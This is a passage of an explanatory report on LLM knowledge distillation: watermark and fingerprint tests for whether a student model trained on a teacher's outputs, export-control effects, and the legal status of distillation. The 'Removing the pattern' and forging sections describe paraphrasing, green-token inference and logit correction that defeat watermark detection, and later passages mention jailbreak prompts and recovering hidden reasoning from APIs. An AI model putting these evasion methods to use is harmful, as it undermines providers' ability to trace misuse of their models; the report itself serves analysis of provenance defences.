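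The test can also give false positives. Prompts taken from the teacher contain watermarked phrases, and a student that repeats those phrases seems to have the watermark even if it never trained on watermarked text. Before Sander and colleagues excluded these repeats, their answers-only test gave such a student an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. Afterwards the average was 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

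### Longer windows and watermarks that don't favour tokens

A watermark is harder to detect in a student's text when its window, the number of preceding tokens that determine the green list, is longer. A longer window means more lists, so the student sees each one less often. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, trained Llama students on 200,000 watermarked answers from GLM-4-9b-chat. The watermark was unmistakable with a window of one token, but with a window of three the researchers couldn't detect it in a million tokens of the student's text. This held for the green-list scheme and for SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini.

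Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, got the opposite result with the same window. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student on mathematical reasoning and detected all three watermarks they tried, including SynthID. The p-value for their own watermark reached 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. But they had the student's weights and the exact traces it had trained on, whereas Pan and colleagues looked only at what their student wrote in response to unrelated web text. If a suspect keeps its model closed, the provider's situation is much closer to that of Pan and colleagues.

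The TextSeal watermark also doesn't favour particular tokens overall. It uses the secret key instead of chance to pick each token, and every token keeps its normal probability when averaged over possible keys. A student trained on the watermarked teacher's outputs improved from 64.5% to 79.9% on school mathematics problems, compared with 75.5% for a student of the unwatermarked teacher, so a copier would have no reason to notice anything wrong with the data.

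### Removing the pattern

Pan and colleagues also tried to remove inherited watermarks. The simplest method was to paraphrase the training data. For two better methods, they first worked out part of the secret rule by comparing the student's predictions before and after training. If a token had become more likely after the same short phrase in many different contexts, it was probably green. They could then avoid those tokens when paraphrasing, or leave the training data alone and lower the tokens' logits when the trained student generated text.

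The table gives median p-values for a green-list watermark with a window of one token.

| Tokens scored | No watermark | Watermark left in | Paraphrased | Paraphrased to avoid green tokens | Corrected while writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.48 | 4 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.002 | 0.69 | 0.099 |
| 20,000 | 0.45 | 4 × 10⁻⁵³ | 0.00001 | 0.74 | 0.034 |
| 30,000 | 0.36 | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 0.0000001 | 0.74 | 0.012 |

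Pan and colleagues conclude that the last two methods removed the watermark thoroughly, and that the last one also preserved what the student had learned. The claim of thorough removal seems too strong for the last method. The test's p-value keeps falling as the tester scores more text, at the rate expected if a faint trace of the watermark remained. If that trend continued, 300,000 tokens would give a p-value of around 10⁻¹². The method's correction also isn't part of the student's weights, so it doesn't protect a developer that publishes them, as DeepSeek does.

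Rewriting the data can leave the student with less of the teacher's ability. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark of defences across several attacks, translating watermarked answers into French and back lowered the student's average accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6%, while paraphrasing lowered it only to 56.1%.

Further training also weakens the trace. In the 2024 experiments, a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text raised the p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. None of these experiments applied reinforcement learning after distillation. In other tests, reinforcement learning undid much of the damage from antidistillation sampling.

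### Fingerprints designed to be learned

An ordinary watermark is meant for identifying text, and the student picks it up by accident. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, instead chose the changes that a student would absorb most readily. Like antidistillation sampling, their method relies on a small proxy model. If the proxy gives token $t$ a probability $q_t$, and the green tokens together have probability $L$, the token's bonus is proportional to

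$$\Delta_t = \begin{cases} q_t\,(1-L) & \text{if } t \text{ is green}\\ -q_t\,L & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the proxy gives two green tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and a third, non-green token a probability of 0.3. The bonuses are 0.18, 0.03 and −0.21. An ordinary watermark would raise both green tokens equally, so it would sometimes make the teacher choose an odd token that teaches the student little.

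In the most realistic test, the tester saw only the student's answers, and the student came from a different model family than the proxy. The method caught 55 of 100 distilled students and flagged none of 100 innocent ones, though the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. An ordinary watermark that did about the same damage to the teacher caught 24. With the method applied, the teacher solved only 67% of the problems, compared with around 80% at a weaker setting.

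Ma and colleagues report that their rewritten reasoning traces can also carry a watermark, which they detected with essentially no false alarms. *ReasMark* (2026) is another reasoning watermark meant to survive distillation.

These methods did badly in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. Antidistillation fingerprinting left no signal in two of three students, which isn't very surprising because each copier made only 1,000 queries. The 2024 watermark test had a more worrying problem. It gave a p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ for a student trained on watermarked answers, and 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ for one trained on ordinary answers by the same attack. Taken at face value, the second result would be overwhelming evidence that the student had trained on watermarked answers, when it had not. Repeated phrases may have caused this false alarm, as they did in Sander and colleagues' own early tests.

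### Style, similarity and the search for a teacher

Watermarks are useless for answers that a provider has already given out without one. Other tests compare finished models as they are.

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier trained to identify which model wrote a text. It chose correctly among ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words in each answer hardly reduced its accuracy, so the models differ mostly in which words they use. But identifying the model that wrote a text doesn't show whether it was trained on another model's outputs. To investigate that, one would have to show that the student's style is closer to the teacher's than it would have been without such training.

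Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, distilled student models for summarising, answering questions and following instructions, then tried to identify which model on a fixed list had taught each one. Shared words and phrases were unreliable clues. Grammatical patterns, such as an article followed by an adjective and a noun, worked better because students tended to use the same ones as their teachers.

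The classifier can only choose from a fixed list of teachers, which is a serious limitation. If the real teacher isn't on the list, the classifier's answer will be wrong, and it may still have high confidence. An investigator would need a "none of these" option and an estimate of how often that option fails. Even a correct match to Claude could be indirect, since the student may have learned from an open model that picked up habits from Claude.

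In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured similarity without trying to identify a teacher model. They used jailbreak prompts to get models to contradict their official identity, and also scored how closely the models' answers resembled those of OpenAI's GPT models. Most well-known models scored high, except Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao. Doubao's result fits the report that ByteDance had banned distillation. Similar answers could also come from web text or similar training methods, and they don't show which model came first.

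Liu and colleagues tested DuFFin, a method that compares a suspect model's answers to hundreds of multiple-choice questions with those of the supposed teacher, in this case Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Three students distilled from the teacher matched its answers on 25%, 25% and 47% of questions. Four controls, which were assumed not to have been trained on its outputs, matched on between 28% and 71%. A randomly chosen student would score higher than a randomly chosen control only 17% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The highest-scoring control was a smaller Qwen model, which Alibaba may have trained using its larger models. That would make it a poor control, but a Mistral model also scored higher than two of the students.

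### Signatures in the output's geometry

The pattern that Finlayson and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 Turbo's probabilities allows a much more exact test of whether outputs came from a particular model, though not of whether one model was trained on another's outputs. In the earlier toy model with six tokens, the last layer always puts the logit of "sofa" halfway between those of "mat" and "moon", so logits that break this rule can't have come from that model. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions has nearly 96,000 such rules.

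A student model can learn from its teacher's text to choose the same words. But the student has its own last layer, and training on the text doesn't make that layer follow the teacher's geometric constraints. The geometry therefore identifies the model that produced an output, but not the teacher that model learned from.

In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), Finlayson and others describe a stricter test. Normalisation places the hidden vectors on a sphere, which the last layer stretches into a high-dimensional ellipse. They argue that producing probabilities that lie on this ellipse is practically impossible without the model's parameters. A test like this could help settle Anthropic's claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek presented Claude's answers as their own, but it would need log probabilities, which Anthropic's API doesn't return.

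### False ownership claims

Many of these tests assume that the accuser is honest. If a provider tries a million keys on a model that was not trained on its outputs, about one will give a p-value below one in a million, and the provider can then present that key as its secret watermark. The p-value is valid only if the provider chose the key before anyone collected the data, which it could prove by depositing a sealed copy with a third party.

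A dishonest owner can also abuse fingerprints based on a model's answers. As evidence of copying, an owner typically presents unusual inputs on which the suspect model gives the same answers as the original. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2024) points out that a dishonest owner can use adversarial examples as these inputs, because they often fool unrelated models in the same way. The attack produced false evidence even against Amazon's image-recognition service.

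Outsiders can also forge watermarks. A student model that inherits a watermark reproduces it in its own text, and *DITTO* (2026) uses this to imitate another model's watermark. *Unified attacks to large language model watermarks* covers both forging and removing watermarks through distillation, and describes the subject as underexplored. A developer that trained on forged text, or on a student's published answers, could test positive without having queried the original provider.

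### Evidence for a court or a sanctions body

Of these tests, only a watermark or fingerprint with a secret key could be strong evidence in court, because its error rate can be calculated and an independent expert could repeat the test. The expert should have the suspect model's weights, run the same test on models known to be innocent, and check that many unrelated keys give no match on the suspect model. Liu and colleagues' false alarm shows why a small p-value isn't enough alone. Getting the weights is easy if the developer has published them, but a US court would struggle to obtain unpublished weights from a company in China.

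A positive result would show only that watermarked text had reached the training data. To connect it to a particular campaign, the provider could use a separate key for the accounts it suspects. Xu and colleagues envisage altering only suspicious traffic. If the finished model showed the pattern of that key and no other, the watermarked text probably would not have come from the web, and account records could link the accounts to a company. The remaining innocent explanation would be that the developer had bought or found the answers without knowing where they came from.

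OpenAI and Anthropic have so far based their public accusations on evidence from accounts and traffic. A sanctions body may accept less proof than a court, and could reasonably treat a close match in style as a reason to investigate. Punishing a company on that basis would be risky, because nobody has measured how often commercial models match this closely when neither was trained on the other's outputs.

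## Evidence on whether distillation makes up for restricted chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to limit the computing power available in China. If Chinese developers can make up for much of that computing power by training on a competitor's answers, the controls achieve less than US officials hoped. Proof that a Chinese developer had trained a model on Claude's answers would not settle the question, because it would not show how much the answers improved the model.

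Developers need chips both to train a model and to run it for customers. Answers from a competitor's model could shorten the training. They could also teach a small model some skills that would otherwise require a larger one, and the small model would take less computing power to run.

### Papers, patents and technical reports

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. Researchers get answers and code from US models, companies write software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepare the results for training smaller Chinese models.

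In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write non-Chinese training material for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o's plans to help train a small model to coordinate AI agents on programming problems.

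A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers with few chips because the American model answers a difficult question once, on the provider's hardware, and the Chinese team can reuse the answer as often as it likes.

Unlike the providers' traffic data, these papers confirm that people trained models on the answers. But the projects cover narrow skills, and GPT-4o was nearly two years old when the Meituan paper came out, so they provide little evidence of how much the best Chinese models depend on American ones. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

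The leading developers' own reports describe a different source of data. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples, according to its V3 report. An internal R1 model generated the reasoning data, and an older DeepSeek model wrote other answers, which people then checked. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek acknowledged only that web pages in V3's training data contained answers from OpenAI's models. These reports are weak evidence that DeepSeek did not deliberately distil American models, since a company has little reason to admit breaking a supplier's terms.

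### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's estimate that V3 cost $5.6 million to train made many people doubt that advanced AI needed so many chips. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the estimate persuaded markets that a frontier model could cost that little.

The V3 report calculates the figure by multiplying the hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with an earlier version of the export controls. The last row of the table shows what DeepSeek later reported for turning V3 into R1.

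| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| **Total for V3** | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |
| Additional training for R1 | 147,000 | $0.29 million |

The V3 total leaves out salaries and earlier research. The NSA, CISA and FBI object that it also leaves out "the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek allegedly obtained through distillation.

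That cost is small if it covers only the teacher's outputs, but far larger if it includes creating the teacher. If GPT-4o had written all 1.5 million of V3's fine-tuning examples at 2,000 tokens each, the 3 billion tokens would have cost $30,000 at $10 per million, or about half a percent of the total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, about six times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

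An article in Just Security, a journal on national security law, argues more broadly that Chinese laboratories extract capabilities without paying for the computing, engineering and safety work behind them. That is a reasonable complaint about who paid for the research, but no training budget includes everything its data cost to create. American developers' budgets, for example, don't include the cost of writing the web pages they train on.

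### How much training data 16 million exchanges could provide

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to three Chinese developers but didn't say how long the answers were. If they averaged 2,000 tokens, or a few pages of text, the total would be 32 billion tokens. The three agencies described billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which suggests an average of roughly the same order of magnitude.

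The amount of text used in pre-training is easier to estimate. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the number of tokens $D$ follows from the total computation $C$ and the number of active parameters $N$:

$$D \approx \frac{C}{6N} = \frac{4.8\times10^{24}}{6\times 22\times10^{9}} \approx 36\ \text{trillion}$$

These are Epoch AI's figures for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token. The table compares the reported exchanges with that amount of text and with the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models.

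| Reported exchanges | Tokens at 2,000 each | Share of 36 trillion | Compared with 800,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February report: 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.001% | 0.2 times |
| All three companies, February report: 16 million | 32 billion | 0.09% | 20 times |
| Alibaba, May to July: 151 million | 302 billion | 0.8% | 190 times |

Even at 10,000 tokens per answer, the Alibaba exchanges would amount to only about 4% of the pre-training text. They could not replace pre-training but could supply far more fine-tuning data than DeepSeek used for its distilled models. The number of exchanges probably overstates the number of useful examples, because a coding task can take several exchanges, a request for a grade may produce only a few words, and copiers discard bad answers. But a small amount of well-chosen text can have a large effect, as the *s1* experiment showed with 1,000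 examples.

Training on the collected text would need few chips. Training V3 took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, according to the V3 report. At that rate, one pass through 32 billion tokens would take a model of V3's size about 5,800 chip-hours, or 0.2% of V3's total. Pre-training accounted for 91% of the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 and R1 together. The additional training for R1, which a competitor's reasoning traces might partly replace, accounted for 5%.

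On these figures, distillation saves little of the computing in the final training run. It could save much more in the research beforehand, which DeepSeek's figures exclude, because working examples would spare developers some of the trial and error of finding a method. Reinforcement learning has also probably taken a larger share of computing since R1, so distillation may now be able to save more.

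### The gap between American and Chinese models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The table compares leading American and Chinese models. SCSP estimated the 2023 gap from a chart and is also the source of the July 2026 scores.

| Date | American model | Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | – | – | About 26 |
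| January 2025 | o1: 142.7 | DeepSeek-R1: 139.3 | 3 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro: 154.0 | Qwen3-Max: 145.3 | 9 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro: 159.4 | Kimi K2.6: 151.6 | 8 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5: 163 | Kimi K3: 158 | 5 |

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The highest American score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the five-point gap in July 2026 corresponds to about four months. The scores are uncertain enough that the margins of error for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlapped in April, so the gap may not really have narrowed from eight points to five.

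Other measures give different impressions of the gap. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7%, although private AI investment was 23 times higher in the United States than in China. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one set of benchmarks to compare models from different years, because a gap on an old test can seem to close as both models approach full marks. They also write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, though it was only about three points behind on the ECI, while Kimi K3 can do many valuable coding tasks.

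K3 may be further behind its rivals than its score indicates. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Moonshot admitted K3 is noticeably worse to use than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Critics on social media accused Chinese developers of training their models to do well on benchmarks. Distillation could produce a model that scores well but is worse to use, but so could a developer's own choice of training tasks.

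### Why the gap can't identify the cause

The timing doesn't fit the simple explanation that distillation closed the gap. Most of the narrowing happened before January 2025, while the three agencies date the campaigns to "at least late 2024". The gap then grew during the first year of the alleged campaigns. Distillation may still have helped, since earlier copying may have gone unnoticed and the gap might have grown more without it.

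Moonshot's results are just as hard to interpret. Its models scored 145.6 on the ECI in November 2025, 148.2 in January 2026, 151.6 in April and 158 in July. Anthropic says Moonshot collected 23 million exchanges over a period that began before the last and largest jump. But K3, the July model, also has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with about 1 trillion for K2. Moonshot says design and training changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into capability. Any of these could explain the jump, and the ECI doesn't measure how much each contributed.

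Good results with little computing don't show whether distillation makes up for restricted chips, either. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking took about a sixteenth of the computation of GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative. GPT-5 scored five points higher. American developers have also become more efficient. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took less than a quarter of GPT-4's computation and scored 14 points higher. But OpenAI could have used its own stronger models to help train gpt-oss, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better engineering and how much from distillation.

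Chinese developers may also have more chips than the export rules suggest. Lambert writes in Interconnects that they have access to meaningful computing power for training, some of it obtained by getting around the controls. They have also had fewer customers to serve, which left more of their chips free for training. A narrow gap between Chinese and American models could therefore reflect evasion of the controls as well as distillation.

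### Estimates of how much distillation helped

Anthropic argues that distillation undermines export controls by letting Chinese companies catch up with fewer chips. It also says that distillation at scale still requires advanced chips, and that the distillation campaigns therefore strengthen the case for the controls. These claims can both be true, because distillation can save a developer research time even if the developer still needs a large base model.

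*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) quotes Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, as saying that the United States was six to nine months ahead and could have been 12 to 18 months ahead without distillation. That would mean distillation had halved the lead. Chhabra was arguing for stricter controls, and the article gives no calculation behind the estimate.

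A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI has narrowed. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. The White House's April memo, reported by ASIS International, was more restrained, saying that distilled models don't match the original's full performance but can appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

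Lambert thinks officials overstate the effect of distillation. After K3's release, he wrote that distillation from American models had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree", and put the gap at perhaps three to five months. He credits good engineering and efficient use of resources, and notes that catching up is cheaper than inventing a new approach. He has visited Moonshot and knows how developers build such models, but he promotes open models and has no access to Moonshot's training data. K3's benchmark results show that Moonshot can build a strong model, but they don't show how it got its data.

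Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The China analyst Kyle Chan testified to Congress in April 2026 that China's AI industry as a whole puts more emphasis on efficiency.

One case in the House committees' report is hard to explain by direct copying. In September 2026, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier, so Zhipu couldn't simply have opened accounts and collected the model's answers. Zhipu may still have learned from other models, since Anthropic says Zhipu used two American companies' models in a project on hacking skills.

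Lambert and Chhabra disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Lambert asks how much distilled text improved one finished model. Chhabra asks how far behind Chinese companies would be if they had never had answers from American models, and so had also gone without the graders, training tasks and programming help those models provide. Access to American models could have helped Chinese companies a lot even if distilled text improved that one model only a little.

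A developer could measure the first effect by training the same base model with and without the American models' answers, using equal computing power. Researchers have made similar comparisons in small experiments, but no company accused of distillation has published one for its leading model. ByteDance is a rough comparison because it reportedly banned distillation and accepted slower progress, but it also differs from its rivals in staff, money and chips.

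Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House's Michael Kratsios argues the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting and stopping distillation. If he is right, the gap should widen now that Anthropic and others have tightened access.

The newest comparison doesn't settle this. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* put Moonshot's latest model 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. That index and the ECI use different scales, so this gap can't be compared with July's five points. Even a wider gap on the same scale could have another cause, such as faster progress by American companies.

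## Whether distilling a competitor's model is theft

A company that trains on the answers of a competitor's model leaves that model intact. Anyone who calls this theft has to say what the company took and who owned it. Providers mostly rely on the contracts that customers accept when they open an account.

### What the contracts forbid and allow

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT and other consumer services, prohibit using "Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit using the API "to develop models that compete with the Services".

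OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't claim to own the answers their models give. OpenAI and Anthropic transfer any rights they have in the answers to the customer, although Anthropic does so only if the customer complies with its terms. Google promises not to claim ownership. A customer who distils one of these models therefore breaks a promise about how to use text that the provider doesn't own.

It isn't always clear which models compete. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to train summarisers, search tools and sentiment classifiers, but not general-purpose chatbots. It also prohibits using outputs "as training targets for models", which, read literally, would rule out a sentiment classifier trained on Claude's labels.

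Developers that publish their weights are often more permissive. DeepSeek's API terms allow "training other models (such as model distillation)". One of its model licences, reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, treats a model distilled from the original as a derivative, so the licence's conditions for derivatives apply to it. Meta banned training other models on the outputs of Llama 2 and Llama 3, but has allowed it since Llama 3.1 if the developer credits Llama. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* requires developers that distribute such a model to give it a name beginning with "Llama".

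### What a provider can get for a breach

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants a better coding model. It buys a million answers from a US provider's model through a reseller that has opened accounts under false names, and trains its own model on them. If the answers average 2,000 tokens and the provider charges $10 per million tokens, the reseller pays the provider $20,000.

The provider can close the accounts and claim damages from the reseller, but the damages may be small. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, here at most $20,000. Anthropic could still ask for a court order against further use. California law governs the contract for customers in China and generally doesn't let people limit their liability for their own fraud, so Anthropic could also sue for fraud.

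Under OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement, a customer who breaks the rule on competing models can owe lost profits, and the limit on total damages doesn't apply to wilful misconduct.

The Shanghai company is harder to sue under the terms because it never accepted them. The provider would have to prove that the reseller was acting for the company, or that the company knowingly got the reseller to break its contract. OpenAI and Anthropic send most disputes to arbitration. China has agreed by treaty to enforce foreign arbitration awards, but an award normally binds only those who agreed to arbitrate. The provider may also struggle to find the assets of a reseller that uses false names.

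*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) objects that if every breach of a provider's terms counted as theft, the word would have no limits. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado) points out that these terms are private contracts. They differ between providers, change often and prohibit some conduct that poses little or no security risk. The provider can hold the Shanghai company liable for the training itself only under a law that also binds people who never agreed to the provider's terms.

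### Copyright in the answers

Copyright binds everyone, but in the United States it protects only works with a human author, as an appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) cites that case in arguing that training on AI outputs doesn't infringe copyright under traditional doctrine. According to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt generally doesn't make someone the author of the result. A provider would therefore have no copyright in most of its model's answers. The Office also rejected the argument that the law should change because foreign companies distil US models.

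The provider may own the copyright in its software, but the Shanghai company never copies the code. It imitates what the model does, and copyright doesn't protect methods or functions. (Sokhansanj considers patents a poor fit too, because training on answers doesn't copy a patented implementation.)

The analysis changes if the answers reproduce text that a person wrote. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, decided in September 2026, the Third Circuit appeals court rejected a fair-use defence from a company that had trained a rival legal search tool on Westlaw's case summaries. Thomson Reuters' human editors had written those summaries, so there was a copyright to infringe. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court emphasized this was not a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in such cases almost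 immediately. After *ROSS*, a company can't assume that training a rival product on protected text is fair use. But the Shanghai company doesn't need a fair-use defence if nobody owns a copyright in the answers.

### Trade secrets and "improper means"

A trade secret claim requires that the owner took reasonable steps to protect a secret and that someone wrongfully got or used it. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, misrepresentation is an improper means of getting a secret, but reverse engineering is not. As Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* explains, paying for API access and studying how a model behaves looks a lot like buying a product and taking it apart.

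The false names weaken that comparison. The Shanghai company didn't itself lie to the provider, but it could be liable if it knew or should have known that the reseller lied. Proving this can be difficult. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI, partly because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). That case wasn't about distillation, but a provider would face a similar problem connecting the company to the reseller's lies.

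The provider would also have to say what the secret was, since any customer can get answers from the model. The law firm Beck Reed Riden describes one theory in which the secret is everything the model learned at a cost of billions of dollars. The most helpful precedent for this theory is *Compulife Software v. Newman*. Compulife kept a private database of life insurance premiums, and anyone could get individual quotes from it online. The defendants used software to collect quotes in bulk. The Eleventh Circuit appeals court let the trade secret claim proceed because the defendants had allegedly acquired enough of the database to threaten Compulife's business.

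In *Compulife*, each insurance quote came from the secret database, so someone with enough quotes had part of the database. A million answers from a model don't contain the provider's weights in this way, and the student model ends up with different weights. Sokhansanj also notes that *Compulife* involved allegations of copied code. The case seems less like ordinary distillation than like the 2024 attack on OpenAI's models, in which researchers calculated secret parameters from the API's answers.

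Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the case would be different if distillers could get a model's full nonpublic reasoning, but that there was no evidence that they could. A month later, researchers reported recovering hidden reasoning from three companies' APIs, and in September both Anthropic and OpenAI accused Moonshot of similar attacks. If the Shanghai company had trained on such text, the provider could point to a specific secret and the encryption it used to protect it.

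No court appears to have decided whether distilling a competitor's language model is lawful. In June 2026, the trade secret lawyer Sarah Tishler told the New York Times that some scholars believe it violates the Defend Trade Secrets Act, but that courts had not explicitly decided this (quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*). Some companies have sued over related conduct. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) describes a February 2025 suit in which OpenEvidence accused a Canadian competitor of misappropriating trade secrets by extracting data from its AI. Sokhansanj mentions a suit over jailbreaking that settled before the court considered the merits.

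### Getting past the provider's controls

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a violation depends on which parts of a system a person is allowed to enter, whatever their purpose. A customer who has a valid account and uses it to train a competing model therefore generally doesn't violate the Act, even if the contract forbids such training.

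The provider would have a reasonable case, however, if the reseller used stolen API keys or kept opening accounts after being banned. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who used other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. The case is less clear if the reseller only gave a false name when opening its first account. The provider would still have to show that the Shanghai company took part in the reseller's conduct. Sokhansanj considers this Act a more promising basis for legal action than trade secret law, but Maldonado doubts that either is enough against coordinated, state-affiliated campaigns.

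The anti-circumvention rule in the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work. Account bans and encryption are technical measures, but AI-written answers and reasoning generally aren't copyrighted works. The provider's software may be copyrighted, but someone who evades a ban can't see the code. US courts have disagreed about whether the circumvention must be connected to copyright infringement. Even if no connection is required, the provider would have to show that its controls protect a copyrighted work.

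Unfair competition law is older and vaguer. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the US Supreme Court ruled against a news agency that took a rival's fresh reports and sold them as its own. Later courts mostly limited this ruling to time-sensitive information, partly because federal copyright law overrides many state-law claims about copying. A model's coding answers keep their value longer than news does, so the precedent fits distillation poorly. State laws against deceptive business practices would apply better to the use of false accounts to query a model than to training on its answers.

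### European and Chinese law

The EU's trade secrets directive allows people to learn a secret by studying or testing a publicly available product. Contracts can restrict reverse engineering, but the Shanghai company didn't sign one. The EU also protects investment in databases, but its Court of Justice has held that the protection covers investment in collecting existing data, not in creating new data. It therefore probably doesn't cover a model's answers.

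Chinese law might suit the provider better. In 2025, China revised its Anti-Unfair Competition Law to ban companies from using fraud or evading technical controls to get data that another company lawfully holds, if doing so harms the other company and disrupts competition. A Chinese court could apply this ban directly to a company in Shanghai. The provider would have to convince the court that answers its model generates on request count as data the provider holds, and the court might have little sympathy for a provider that refuses to serve Chinese customers.

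Chinese copyright law is less promising. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture, but gave the copyright to the user who wrote the prompts. By that reasoning, any rights in the million answers would belong to whoever asked the questions.

### Objections to the copying and objections to the access

*The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, 2026) ties the legal stakes to how the developer got access to the teacher model and which contracts or laws limited that access. Moral objections can also depend on access. The table shows which objections would remain if the Shanghai company had bought access under its own name but still broken the terms, and which would remain if the provider had permitted the training.

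| Objection | Open purchase, against the terms | Training with permission |
|---|---|---|
| False names and stolen payment cards | No | No |
| Broken promise | Yes | No |
| Free-riding on costly research | Yes | Mostly no, since the provider could charge for it |
| Lost safeguards | Yes | Yes |

Few people defend the use of false names. Maldonado calls the distillation campaigns model theft and Sokhansanj rejects that label, but both want the law to target account fraud and the evasion of access controls rather than the technique itself.

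AI companies seem to break each other's terms of service often. Elon Musk acknowledged in court in 2026 that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to at least some extent, and said that AI companies generally distil one another. If he is right, a US company that condemns only Chinese developers for breaking its terms is applying them selectively. It can still reasonably treat a campaign with thousands of fake accounts as worse than a small experiment.

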